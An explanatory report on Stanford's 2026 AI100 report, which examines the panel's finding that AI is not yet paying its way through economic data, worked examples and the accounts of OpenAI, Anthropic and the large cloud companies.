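# Stanford's 2026 AI100 report and its finding that AI is not yet paying its way

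## What is AI100, and how was its 2026 report made?

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, is a Stanford University project that assesses the state of artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on society. Every five years, a new group of experts writes a report for it. The first two reports came out in 2016 and 2021, and the third, *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI*, came out on 10 November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, quotes the 2026 report's economic conclusion that "AI is not yet paying its way." The experts also concluded that governments agree on little about how to govern AI.

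### Origins and organisation

AI100 was the idea of Eric Horvitz, a Stanford graduate and computer scientist at Microsoft Research. In 2008, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society, he commissioned a one-year study of AI's long-term future. One group of researchers studied the near term, another the more speculative long-term outcomes, and a third the legal and ethical problems. They met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 2009 and came away broadly optimistic, with a list of concerns that needed more work.

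Horvitz (2014), in *Reflections and Framing*, explained that many of those concerns were too large for a single study. He wanted a programme that would return to them for a century and build up an archive. He thought a university would be the most stable host. He proposed the programme to colleagues at Stanford in early 2014, the university accepted it that June, and work began in 2015. An endowment pays for the study "for as long as Stanford exists", according to Horvitz (2016), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*.

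Horvitz's founding memo lists many topics, including privacy, warfare, criminal uses of AI, the possible loss of control over very capable systems, and delays in turning AI advances into real-world value. Horvitz thought that hospitals, schools and transport systems were failing to use helpful prototypes, and he expected the harm from these missed opportunities to keep outweighing the concerns others had raised about AI. The 2026 finding on AI's economic returns concerns a similar gap between what the technology can do and what people gain from it, but with far more money at stake.

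A Standing Committee with rotating membership oversees the study, frames the questions, commissions each report and recruits a Study Panel to write it. Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, chairs the committee, and the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) handles the administration. AI100 describes the committee's members as leaders from fields that include computer science, sociology, ethics and economics, and the panel's members as researchers who build AI systems or study their effects on society.

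AI100 is easy to confuse with the AI Index, another Stanford publication. AI100 helped to start the Index, according to Lab Manager's *Survey of AI Trends Finds Advances in Working with Human Languages*, and HAI now houses both. The Index comes out every year and consists mainly of data, such as how much companies invested in AI last year. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) has nine chapters of charts and figures, on subjects from technical performance and the economy to medicine and public opinion. The Index has its own steering committee, although Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, sits on both that committee and the AI100 panel. AI100 offers a panel's opinion of what such data mean, and another five years later.

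### The terms the panel uses

Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code in response to a request. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022, are the most familiar examples.

Those chatbots run on large language models, a kind of generative AI. A large language model is built around a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes a piece of text and calculates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

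Training sets the network's parameters. The training software feeds the network a passage, compares the network's prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Its training reportedly used about 25,000 specialised chips, at $10,000 each, for about 100 days. By one estimate, the electricity could have supplied about 4,500 average American homes for a year.

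Scaling means improving models by giving them more compute and training data, usually with a larger network. Panel member Iyad Rahwan, who directs research on humans and machines at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, explained why scaling matters in an hpd interview, *KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden* (2026). He said AI researchers used to think smarter machines would require new scientific insights, and then found they only had to scale up ideas they already had.

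A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Inference-time compute is the computation a model does while answering, after training has ended. So-called reasoning models use a lot of it because they write out many intermediate steps before they reply.

### The 2026 panel

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at the University of Oxford, chaired a panel of 12. Constantin names three other members: Walsh; Peter Norvig, a former research director at Google and co-author of a standard AI textbook; and Sara Hooker, who previously led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved* (Winter, 2026) adds three who work in Germany: Rahwan, Lucie Flek of the University of Bonn and the Lamarr Institute, and Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt. Flek and Gurevych both specialise in how computers process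 human language.

These seven are mostly computer scientists at universities and research institutes, with some industry experience. Rahwan is the closest to a social scientist. In 2019 he brought together economists, psychologists, political scientists and others to argue that computer scientists lack some of the tools for studying how their systems affect society.

None of the seven is an economist or a specialist in international relations. This affects how far to trust the panel's conclusions about money and diplomacy, though one of the five remaining seats may belong to such a person. The 2021 panel did include one. The author list in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) 2021 report released* (Smith, 2021) includes Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military technology, along with the sociologist Karen Levy and the philosopher Shannon Vallor.

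AI100 also used an essay prize to look for at least one panellist outside computer science. Samantha Shorey, then a communication scholar at the University of Texas at Austin, won a place that way, according to The Daily Texan's *UT professor to join Stanford panel on AI research* (2023). Her essay was about essential workers. In the passage that the Moody College of Communication's *UT Austin assistant professor appointed to expert panel on artificial intelligence* quotes, she argued that these workers are the most likely both to have to manage AI's early failings and to lose their jobs once it works as intended. It is unclear whether she was still on the panel when it finished three years later.

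Rahwan said in his interview that coordinating the authors was a great challenge because they were busy and in several time zones. Some of them met during a conference in Singapore, but they made most of their progress at an intensive writing workshop that Wooldridge organised in Oxford in early 2026. Colleagues and the Standing Committee then gave many rounds of comments.

### Questions, deep dives and takeaways

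The body of the report consists of two deep dives and the panel's answers to 12 standing questions about AI's advances, opportunities, dangers and effects on society. Each panel gets the same questions so that readers can compare answers across years. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) lists reasoning models, competition between states over compute and data, and the disputed evidence on work among the subjects covered.

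The panel then condensed its conclusions into key takeaways. There happen to be 12 of these too, but they are headline findings and do not answer the standing questions one by one. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists all 12. In brief:

1. Scaling drove the main advances in generative AI over the past five years. Data and compute are now holding it back, and developers are turning to reasoning models and inference-time compute.
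2. AI is disrupting the creative industries, mathematics and software development, which people had thought safe from it.
3. AI is speeding up science, and it raises new grand challenges for scientists.
4. Investment in AI infrastructure is larger and faster than anything before it. It props up parts of the US economy, feeds fears of a financial bubble and strains supplies of energy and fresh water.
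5. A few American and Chinese organisations dominate frontier development, and other countries worry about who will own the best systems and who will have access to them.
6. Cybersecurity has become a major area of AI misuse, and powerful AI systems might cause real harm there.
7. Military AI has moved from speculation to active wars, and it is changing them.
8. People can no longer assume that a photograph or recording is trustworthy evidence.
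9. AI is reshaping billions of lives, while the public has had little say in it.
10. Some risks that once looked like science fiction are emerging, and older ethical concerns need more attention.
11. AI governance is fragmented. Governments increasingly treat it as a matter of national security and share little consensus on where it should go.
12. Few people foresaw where AI would be today, and the next five years may be just as surprising if the pace holds.

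A German version from the University of Bonn, idw's *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (2026), is more detailed in places. For example, it mentions scientific research that once took years and now takes months or weeks. It also predicts that other fields whose members believe they are immune to AI will probably change soon.

This list does not include the sentence about AI not paying its way, which comes from the report itself. The closest takeaway, the fourth, covers the size of the investment and the strain it causes, but not the returns. The eleventh covers AI governance in general, and safety is only one part of that. A government could accept common safety tests and still disagree with its rivals about export controls or military use.

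### What kind of evidence the report is

The panel's members read published work, discussed it and wrote down what they could all endorse. They collected no new data, so the report is expert judgement, and how much weight it deserves depends on the claim.

The panel's judgment is valuable on technical matters, such as why language models improved so quickly, because several of its members have spent their careers on such systems. Readers can check some other claims without trusting the panel, such as one Constantin cites, that the chipmaker Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of US stock market gains in 2025.

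By Constantin's account, the panel found that AI's economic impact does not show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. A review of this kind can show that informed people did not find gains in the available evidence, but not that there are none. Real gains may be too recent, too small or too badly measured to appear in national statistics, and a panel without its own data cannot tell these cases apart. The finding is therefore only as reliable as the company accounts and economic studies behind it, so testing it means examining those sources.

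Published work also lacks some information that expertise cannot supply. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training datasets or the length of training for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Outsiders can still estimate training compute. A panel of mostly academic authors has to work partly from estimates on questions such as how close the leading companies are to running out of data.

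Some of the report's conclusions are value judgements. One of its arguments, as Stanford HAI summarises it, is that society should treat AI deployment as a collective choice and that nothing about it is technologically inevitable. The complaint that the public has had little say is also at least partly a value judgement. Surveys and records of consultations can show how much say people had, but whether that was too little depends on how much one thinks they were owed.

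The panel's forecasts deserve more caution than its descriptions, because the 2021 panel, in Rahwan's words, failed to foresee the "ChatGPT moment". The descriptions also age quickly, as the panel acknowledged when it warned readers that its report would be "out of date by the time you read it". Most of the drafting took place in early 2026. An early event notice, Stanford HAI's *Mike Wooldridge* (2026), gave October as the release date, but the report came out a month later. Full-year economic figures for 2026 did not yet exist.

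## What does "AI is not yet paying its way" mean?

The sentence is part of the panel's warning about the money going into AI. In Constantin's account, it follows a passage on the boom in data centres and chips, and the panel's reason for it is that AI's effect is missing from macroeconomic data and companies' returns. Macroeconomic data are figures for a whole economy, such as total output, employment and productivity (here, output per hour worked). A company's return is what it gets back from an investment compared with what it put in. In the passage on the finding, Constantin names none of the studies behind it.

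Something pays its way when it brings in at least as much as it costs, so AI could do a lot of good without paying its way. This would be true if, for example, a country spent $300 billion a year on AI and got $200 billion of value back. But the panel's reason for saying AI is not yet paying its way is that the gains are hard to find at all.

Spending on AI is easy to find in the national figures. When a company builds a data centre, statisticians count the spending as investment, which is part of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. They count it whether or not the data centre ever earns anything. The panel most likely means that the *use* of AI has no clear effect on the national figures, since it also says that AI investment is propping up parts of the US economy.

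*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found much the same split. Investment in data centres had climbed sharply and prices of inputs such as memory chips had risen, while AI's effect on productivity across the economy appeared small. The economists did most of their analysis in June 2026, a few months after the panel did most of its drafting.

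### Four claims the phrase can cover

A reader could take the phrase to mean any of these:

- The companies that build AI do not earn back what they spend on it.
- The companies that use AI get no return on it.
- AI has not raised national productivity.
- People gain nothing of value from AI.

The panel comes closest to asserting the claim about productivity, the national figure where the effects of a labour-saving technology ought to appear. US productivity growth has picked up recently, but Carollo and colleagues think the causes probably predate the spread of generative AI. Proving the panel wrong would require showing that AI caused part of the increase, which is much harder than showing that growth increased.

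The panel also makes a claim about "companies' returns", which could refer to the companies that build AI, the companies that buy it, or both. The surrounding passage is about data centres and chips, which suggests the builders, but the words "economic impact" suggest the buyers, because most of AI's effect on the wider economy has to come through them.

Other evidence partly supports both versions. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports that AI companies' revenue is growing unusually fast by historical standards, but that the bills for computing and infrastructure have never been higher. Among buyers, Moore (2026) reported in *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms* that only technology firms were benefiting so far. If some firms are benefiting, the panel's statement must be about companies overall. Many companies also have no return to measure, since most US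 firms use AI lightly or not at all, according to Carollo and colleagues.

The statement also cannot be true of every company in the AI business. Developers' spending on chips is income for Nvidia, and the panel points out that Nvidia accounts for a large share of the stock market's gains.

The panel does not claim that people gain nothing from AI. Its chair, Wooldridge, called AI tools "an everyday reality, used by millions of people", and the panel credits AI with speeding up science. Stanford HAI estimates that the US consumer surplus from generative AI, meaning what the tools are worth to users beyond what they pay, had reached $172 billion a year by early 2026. Most of the tools are free or nearly free, so little of this value would appear in either of the places the panel mentions.

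### An invented example

A hypothetical country has 10 million workers and one AI developer. The developer sells an assistant to 1,000 firms of 100 employees each, for $50 per employee per month. Each firm pays $60,000 a year but costs the developer $90,000 to serve. Another 2 million people use a free version, which costs the developer $15 per person per year. The developer takes in $60 million a year, spends $120 million and loses $60 million.

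At the firms, the assistant saves each employee one hour in a 40-hour week. Over a working year of 46 weeks, that is 4,600 hours per firm, worth $184,000 if an hour of labour costs $40. After paying for the assistant, each firm is $124,000 better off if its employees do something useful with the time. Each person on the free version would be willing to pay $20 a month for it, so they get $240 of value a year for free.

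The national statistics barely move. The 1,000 firms employ 1% of the country's workers and save 2.5% of their working time, so national output per hour rises by about 0.025%. Statisticians usually publish productivity growth to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, which is too coarse to show this. GDP also leaves out the free users' gain of $480 million, because it values products at their prices and this one is free.

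In this country the developer is losing money, its customers and free users are gaining, and the productivity figures look flat. Now suppose the developer triples its price and every firm remains a customer.

| Per year | At $50 a month | At $150 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit or loss | –$60 million | +$60 million |
| Gain to the 1,000 firms | $124 million | $4 million |
| Gain to free users | $480 million | $480 million |
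| Rise in national output per hour | 0.025% | 0.025% |

At the higher price, the assistant is just as useful as before, but the developer makes a good profit and the firms gain almost nothing. A developer's losses can therefore mean its customers are getting a bargain. In practice, some firms would cancel or a competitor would undercut the developer, so it might never make that profit.

The firms' gain also depends on how employees spend the hour they save. If they spend it chatting, their week is more pleasant, but each firm has paid $60,000 for nothing and national productivity does not rise. The developer's accounts are the same either way.

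### What "not yet" commits the panel to

With "not yet," the panel claims that the gains had not appeared by the time it wrote. The phrase also suggests that they may come later, but the sentence gives no date or amount, so it would be just as true in 2031 if AI were still failing to cover its costs.

Early losses are weak evidence about long-run returns, because investors in large projects spend first and earn later. Suppose two companies each spend $1 billion on a data centre that takes two years to build. One data centre then brings in $250 million a year after running costs, so its owner recovers the $1 billion by the end of the sixth year. The other brings in $100 million a year for five years, until its chips wear out, so its owner recovers only half. At the end of the second year, both companies have spent $1 billion and earned nothing, so "not yet paying its way" describes both the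 good investment and the bad one.

Most firms use AI little, which could explain a delay in its benefits. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing rapidly, and if the gains depend on wide and intensive use, much of the benefit may be yet to come. But low use could also mean that many firms have considered AI and seen little reason to pay for it. Evidence on whether the firms that already use AI heavily are doing better because of it would help show which explanation is right.

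### How AI can transform a field without paying its way

The panel also says that AI is "already transforming" the creative industries, mathematics and software development. This is compatible with AI not yet paying its way, because a technology can change how people work, and who gets the work, without anyone earning more.

The German version of the takeaway, which idw published, adds that these fields join a long list of industries that technology has upended over the past 30 years, from journalism and music to retail. The web changed journalism and music so that for years many newspapers and record companies earned less, while readers and listeners got more for less money. If AI does the same to illustrators or composers, it could transform their industries and still reduce those industries' income.

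Mathematics employs few people, and most of its results have no price. National accounts mostly value university research at its cost. A proof that took a week instead of a year would therefore add nothing extra to GDP, however important it was.

Software is a harder case for the panel because it is a large industry that sells what it makes, so gains there should eventually reach companies' returns. Carollo and colleagues find that the companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output. But gross output is roughly an industry's sales before subtracting the cost of inputs, so a developer that loses money on every customer still adds to it.

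The panel's two statements are compatible if the gains so far are concentrated in a few industries and have not yet raised the averages. That explanation will weaken with time. If software companies spent several more years changing how they work without producing or earning more, it would be hard to argue that the transformation had much economic value.

### How the press reported it

Constantin's article had two headlines. The one at the top of the page was about scaling, while the one for search engines and social media quoted the sentence about AI not paying its way. The summary under the main headline described AI investment as "not yet paying off", which is a little narrower than the panel's wording because it concerns only the money that investors put in.

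Most other headlines left the finding out. Stanford's own article, linked from Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*, was titled "The World Has Changed". Stanford HAI also links to a Financial Times piece about keeping society involved in decisions on AI, "The Dangers Of AI 'Handoverism'". Smith's headline was that AI had entered the mainstream, and idw's was similar. Both covered only the 12 takeaways, which probably explains why neither mentioned the finding.

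Moore's "zero financial payoff" headline appeared two weeks before the AI100 report and was unrelated to it, although a reader could easily confuse the two. The headline's claim about the size of the return is stronger, but it applies only to "many firms".

The Russian newspaper Kommersant, drawing on Japan's Yomiuri, led with diplomacy under the headline *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), or "Five-year cycle of talks on AI safety brought no progress". Five years is the gap between AI100 reports, but the talks described in the article followed a British summit in 2023. The article also reports the panel's observation that these talks have shifted from safety towards the economic benefits of using AI. Governments have therefore been giving more attention to gains that the panel could not yet find in the data.

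## Do the companies that build AI earn back what they spend?

On the whole, they do not yet. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue, while its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, nearly broke even. Both rent most of their computing power from bigger technology companies. Five of those companies will probably spend more on data centres and other long-term assets this year than their operations generate in cash.

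### How much they are spending

The panel concluded that investment in data centres and chips has surpassed earlier booms, Constantin reports. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reached a similar conclusion by estimating the cost of a data centre and the number that companies plan to build in the US. On these estimates, the buildout will cost about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of US GDP a year. That is a larger share than canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecommunications took in their booms. Much of this spending is a forecast, and companies could still cancel projects they have not started.

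Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Google's owner, Alphabet, do a large part of the spending. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, their combined capital expenditure, meaning spending on lasting assets such as buildings and chips, rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion. That would be the first year in which the five companies spent more on such assets than their operations brought in, so they would have to borrow, use savings or find other investors to cover the rest. Some of the spending is on things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

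Stanford HAI counts $582 billion of corporate investment in AI worldwide in 2025, more than double the year before. That total covers takeovers and purchases of shares in AI companies. It makes no sense to add it to the capital expenditure, because buying a company doesn't build a data centre.

In July 2025 Nvidia, the chipmaker whose weight in the stock market the panel noted, became the first public company worth $4 trillion. That figure is the total price of its shares, which reflects the profits investors expect, so it shows that they expect the data-centre builders to keep buying Nvidia's chips. The builders might do that for years without earning the money back. Many pension and index funds hold shares in proportion to companies' market value, so a fall in Nvidia's price would also hurt people who never decided to invest in AI.

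### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and lose

The writer Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business exceed its revenue, before interest, tax and changes in the value of its investments. Nearly half of OpenAI's costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power.

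OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Its adjusted operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Its adjusted costs, the sum of revenue and loss, rose from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion, an increase of $4.1 billion compared with $3.3 billion for revenue. The loss per dollar of revenue still fell, from about $1.50 to $1.09.

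"Adjusted" figures leave out some costs. OpenAI's excludes the shares it gives employees as pay, which were worth $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. With those shares included, OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion. Paying people in shares uses no cash, but it gives away part of the company, so shareholders bear the cost.

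Anthropic's accounts became public in late October 2026, when it filed to sell shares on the stock market. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from the $1.4 billion that The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reports for the same quarter a year earlier.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
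| Growth since the second quarter | almost 50% | about 47% |
| Adjusted operating result | –$10.9 billion | about +$2.5 billion |
| Operating result including pay in shares | about –$13.5 billion | –$0.6 billion |

Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter but returned to a loss in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Whether the company is profitable depends on the measure. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) forecast a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion, which Anthropic achieved on the adjusted measure but not on the ordinary one.

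AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a far larger loss. Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but $94 billion of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that lenders could exchange for shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to record the increase in what it owed as a loss. It did not pay out that $94 billion, and the charge does not show whether selling AI is profitable.

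Anthropic's cash position is much better. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. The company spent only $482 million on lasting assets, because its suppliers had bought most of the chips and buildings.

The panel's claim that AI was not paying its way fitted Anthropic well when the panel started writing. By the time the report came out, the claim still fitted OpenAI but fitted Anthropic much less well. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing infrastructure. By the second quarter of 2026, it took in $2.08. The panel drafted most of its report between those two points.

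### Counting partner sales

Anthropic reports higher revenue than OpenAI partly because the two companies count it differently. Both sell some of their services through cloud companies. Dina notes that Anthropic counts the full value of those sales, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them.

If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model and the cloud company keeps $30, the developer is left with $70. Under gross counting, the developer reports $100 of revenue and a $30 cost, while under net counting it reports only the $70 as revenue.

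Accounting rules limit the developer's choice. A company that controls the service before the customer receives it is the "principal" and reports the full price, while a company that only arranges the sale is an "agent" and reports its fee. Contracts between AI developers and cloud companies can make it hard to tell which company controls the service. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* predicted that US regulators and large investors would look closely at how Anthropic had classified its sales.

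Differences like this make it hard to compare annualized revenue figures, which scale a recent month's or quarter's revenue up to a full year. According to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. A switch from gross to net counting could cause such a drop without any loss of business.

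Gross counting can also make a company's margins look better. For example, if it raised OpenAI's third-quarter revenue from $10 billion to $14 billion, the company's adjusted loss would fall from 109% of revenue to 78%, but the loss would still be $10.9 billion. The dollar loss is therefore a safer measure of whether a developer earns back what it spends.

### Serving a model and training the next one

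A developer has two kinds of computing cost. The first is serving a model, which means running it to answer customers' requests, and this cost rises with every request. The second is training the next model, which costs the same however many people use it, and which the developer has to pay for before it can sell that model.

In an invented example, a company spends $1 billion training model A in its first year. In the second year, A brings in $3 billion and costs $1.2 billion to serve, so it has made a profit of $0.8 billion over its life. But the company also spends $4 billion that year training model B, so it reports a loss of $2.2 billion. If each later model does as well in proportion and training spending keeps quadrupling, the company will report larger losses each year even though every model makes money over its life.

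Optimists can therefore read a developer's losses as investment in a bigger product, but this reading is less convincing if the developer has to keep training models to keep its customers. The events of 2026 suggest that it does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals'. OpenAI recovered in the same months with new models and steep price cuts, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). If customers move to whichever company currently has the better model, training is closer to a running cost such as rent than to the one-off cost of building a factory.

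PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin in the second quarter at about 44%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. It normally leaves out the cost of training, so a developer with a healthy gross margin can easily lose money overall. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which also subtracts the cost of training, other research, staff and sales, was much lower, at 10% for the first half of the year.

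### A payback calculation

Van Nieuwerburgh's cost estimates can be used to calculate roughly how much revenue a data centre needs to bring in. A site that draws one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion, including about $28 billion for chips and other computing equipment and $13 billion for the buildings and power supply. The other numbers below are assumptions.

1. **Spread the cost of the equipment over its life.** If the chips are useful for three years, $28 billion comes to $9.3 billion a year. If they are useful for six, it comes to $4.7 billion.
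2. **Do the same for the buildings and power supply.** Over 20 years, $13 billion comes to $0.65 billion a year.
3. **Add running costs of $2 billion a year.** Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would account for about $0.7 billion of this, and staff, repairs and insurance for the rest. The site now costs $12.0 billion a year with three-year chips and $7.3 billion with six-year chips.
4. **Allow for the developer's other costs.** Say that 60 cents of each dollar of revenue is available to pay for computing, and the rest goes on staff, sales and so on. The developer then needs revenue of $20.0 billion a year with three-year chips and $12.2 billion with six-year chips.

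The 60 cents is close to what Anthropic actually spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, which was about 55 cents per dollar of revenue, judging by the totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

So far nobody has made a profit on the $41 billion, and investors will want one. The next table shows the six-year case with one assumption changed at a time.

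| Assumption | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|
| Six-year chips, as above | $12.2 billion |
| Buildings last 10 years instead of 20 | $13.3 billion |
| 50 cents of each dollar is available for computing, not 60 | $14.6 billion |
| Running costs double to $4 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Investors require a return of 10% a year | $16.6 billion |
| Chips last three years instead of six | $20.0 billion |

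The lifespan of the chips matters most over these ranges, because the equipment is about two thirds of the cost and wears out soonest. The share of revenue available for computing could matter more in principle, since halving it would double the revenue needed. But a developer has some control over that share through what it spends on staff and sales, while neither it nor its landlord controls how soon a better chip comes out.

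A chip that still works after six years may have stopped being worth running long before then. If a new chip does the same work for half the price and half the electricity, owners of old chips have to charge less rent to keep customers. Van Nieuwerburgh lists this obsolescence among the main risks for people who lend money to build data centres.

The assumption also affects the profits that cloud companies report today. A company that expects its $28 billion of equipment to last six years subtracts $4.7 billion a year from its profits. If the equipment is worthless after three years, the company has to write off the remaining $14 billion at once, and the profits it reported earlier were too high. A developer that rents the equipment might look profitable in the meantime because the cloud company set the rent too low.

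By the same arithmetic, the five companies' capital expenditure of $800 billion a year would require about $240 billion of annual revenue if chips last six years and $390 billion if they last three. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of roughly $118 billion in the autumn of 2026, based on OpenAI's own figure and four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The comparison is rough because the five companies also use their data centres for advertising, search and ordinary cloud services, and much of what they paid for in 2026 is not running yet. On the other hand, the calculation covers only one year's spending, and each further year at this rate would add the same amount to the revenue required.

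### The case that this is a bubble

A bubble is a period when investors push prices far above what later earnings will justify. In Smith's list of takeaways, the panel mentions fears of a bubble without endorsing them. The Straits Times described investors as increasingly nervous about how much money is going into AI. Landymore reports that OpenAI's smaller revenue figure prompted more talk of a bubble, because some observers took it as an admission that AI companies' business models were weaker than their leaders had claimed.

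One worry is debt. Van Nieuwerburgh says technology companies increasingly avoid borrowing in their own names. Instead, a separate company borrows the money, builds the data centre, rents it to the technology company and uses the rent to repay the lenders. His main example is Meta's Hyperion data centre. The arrangement lets more investors take part, and lenders can feel safe with a tenant as rich as Meta. But the separate company may carry a lot of debt while Meta's own accounts show little, so it is hard to see who would lose money if demand fell. Many of the loans also last longer than the chips are likely to stay valuable.

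Commitments to buy compute are even larger. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, AP reports, about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). About $70 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

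OpenAI has made similar promises. In 2025 it signed a five-year, $300 billion contract with Oracle that starts in 2027, according to Stanford HAI. The contract averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annualized revenue in the autumn of 2026.

The developers' customers have made no promises on this scale. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that Anthropic's margins would come under great pressure if demand slowed, since its customers can leave at any time. Tully looked at seven of Anthropic's contracts, worth a total of $630 billion, and found that Anthropic could not cancel about 70% of them by value. It would have to pay for that capacity even if the computers stood idle.

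Critics also object that suppliers finance their own customers. InterCapital reports that Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest up to another $25 billion in Anthropic, a large customer of Amazon's cloud. If Amazon invested $5 billion and Anthropic spent it all on Amazon's cloud, Amazon would get its money back, report $5 billion of extra sales and own part of Anthropic, but no outside customer would have paid for anything. Amazon also raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to company accounts quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. It did so because new investors had paid a higher price for Anthropic's shares.

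This objection is stronger against OpenAI than against Anthropic. Amazon's investment cannot explain why 11,900 businesses were each spending more than $100,000 a year with Anthropic, up from 950 a year earlier. OpenAI's customers covered slightly less than half of its adjusted costs in the third quarter. Investors have to cover most of the rest, so their money funds some of what OpenAI's suppliers record as demand for AI.

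The final worry is that fast growth may not continue. Dina reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by only 18% in the second quarter of 2026, then by almost 50% in the third. One slow quarter is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, but a longer run of slow quarters would matter a great deal because OpenAI has planned its spending for a much larger company.

### The case that this is ordinary early investment

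Mowshowitz, who writes about the AI industry, says that "Anthropic is profitable." He sets aside the accounting charge on the notes and points to the cash that came in during the first half of the year. He adds that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, so building one of the world's largest AI businesses had used very little of its investors' money. Brookhart and colleagues, who analyse the chip and AI industries, had already called Anthropic the clear winner in making money from AI models.

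The cash figures are good evidence that Anthropic's sales can cover its current bills. But the $10 billion is less impressive than it sounds, because Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May and had little time to spend it. Anthropic also needed little money for data centres because companies such as Amazon had paid for them. Those companies earn their money back only if Anthropic keeps renting the data centres for years.

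The optimists' best argument is that revenue is growing fast. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter and about 47% in the third. Although that is a sharp slowdown, four quarters of 47% growth would still more than quadruple revenue. Data centres take time to build, so a company that expects to grow this fast has to order them well before it has the customers to pay for them. Spending on that scale would be ruinous if growth fell to 10% a year, which is why both sides care so much about quarterly sales.

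AI models are also getting cheaper to run. The cost has fallen 280-fold since 2022, according to the 2025 AI Index, as cited in Fast Feed's *Stanford's AI Index*. This doesn't necessarily make a developer profitable, because its rivals' costs fall too and competition drives prices down, as OpenAI's price cuts show. Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, thinks Anthropic can still benefit if use of Claude grows faster than prices drop. If the price of a request halves, for example, revenue rises only if customers make more than twice as many requests.

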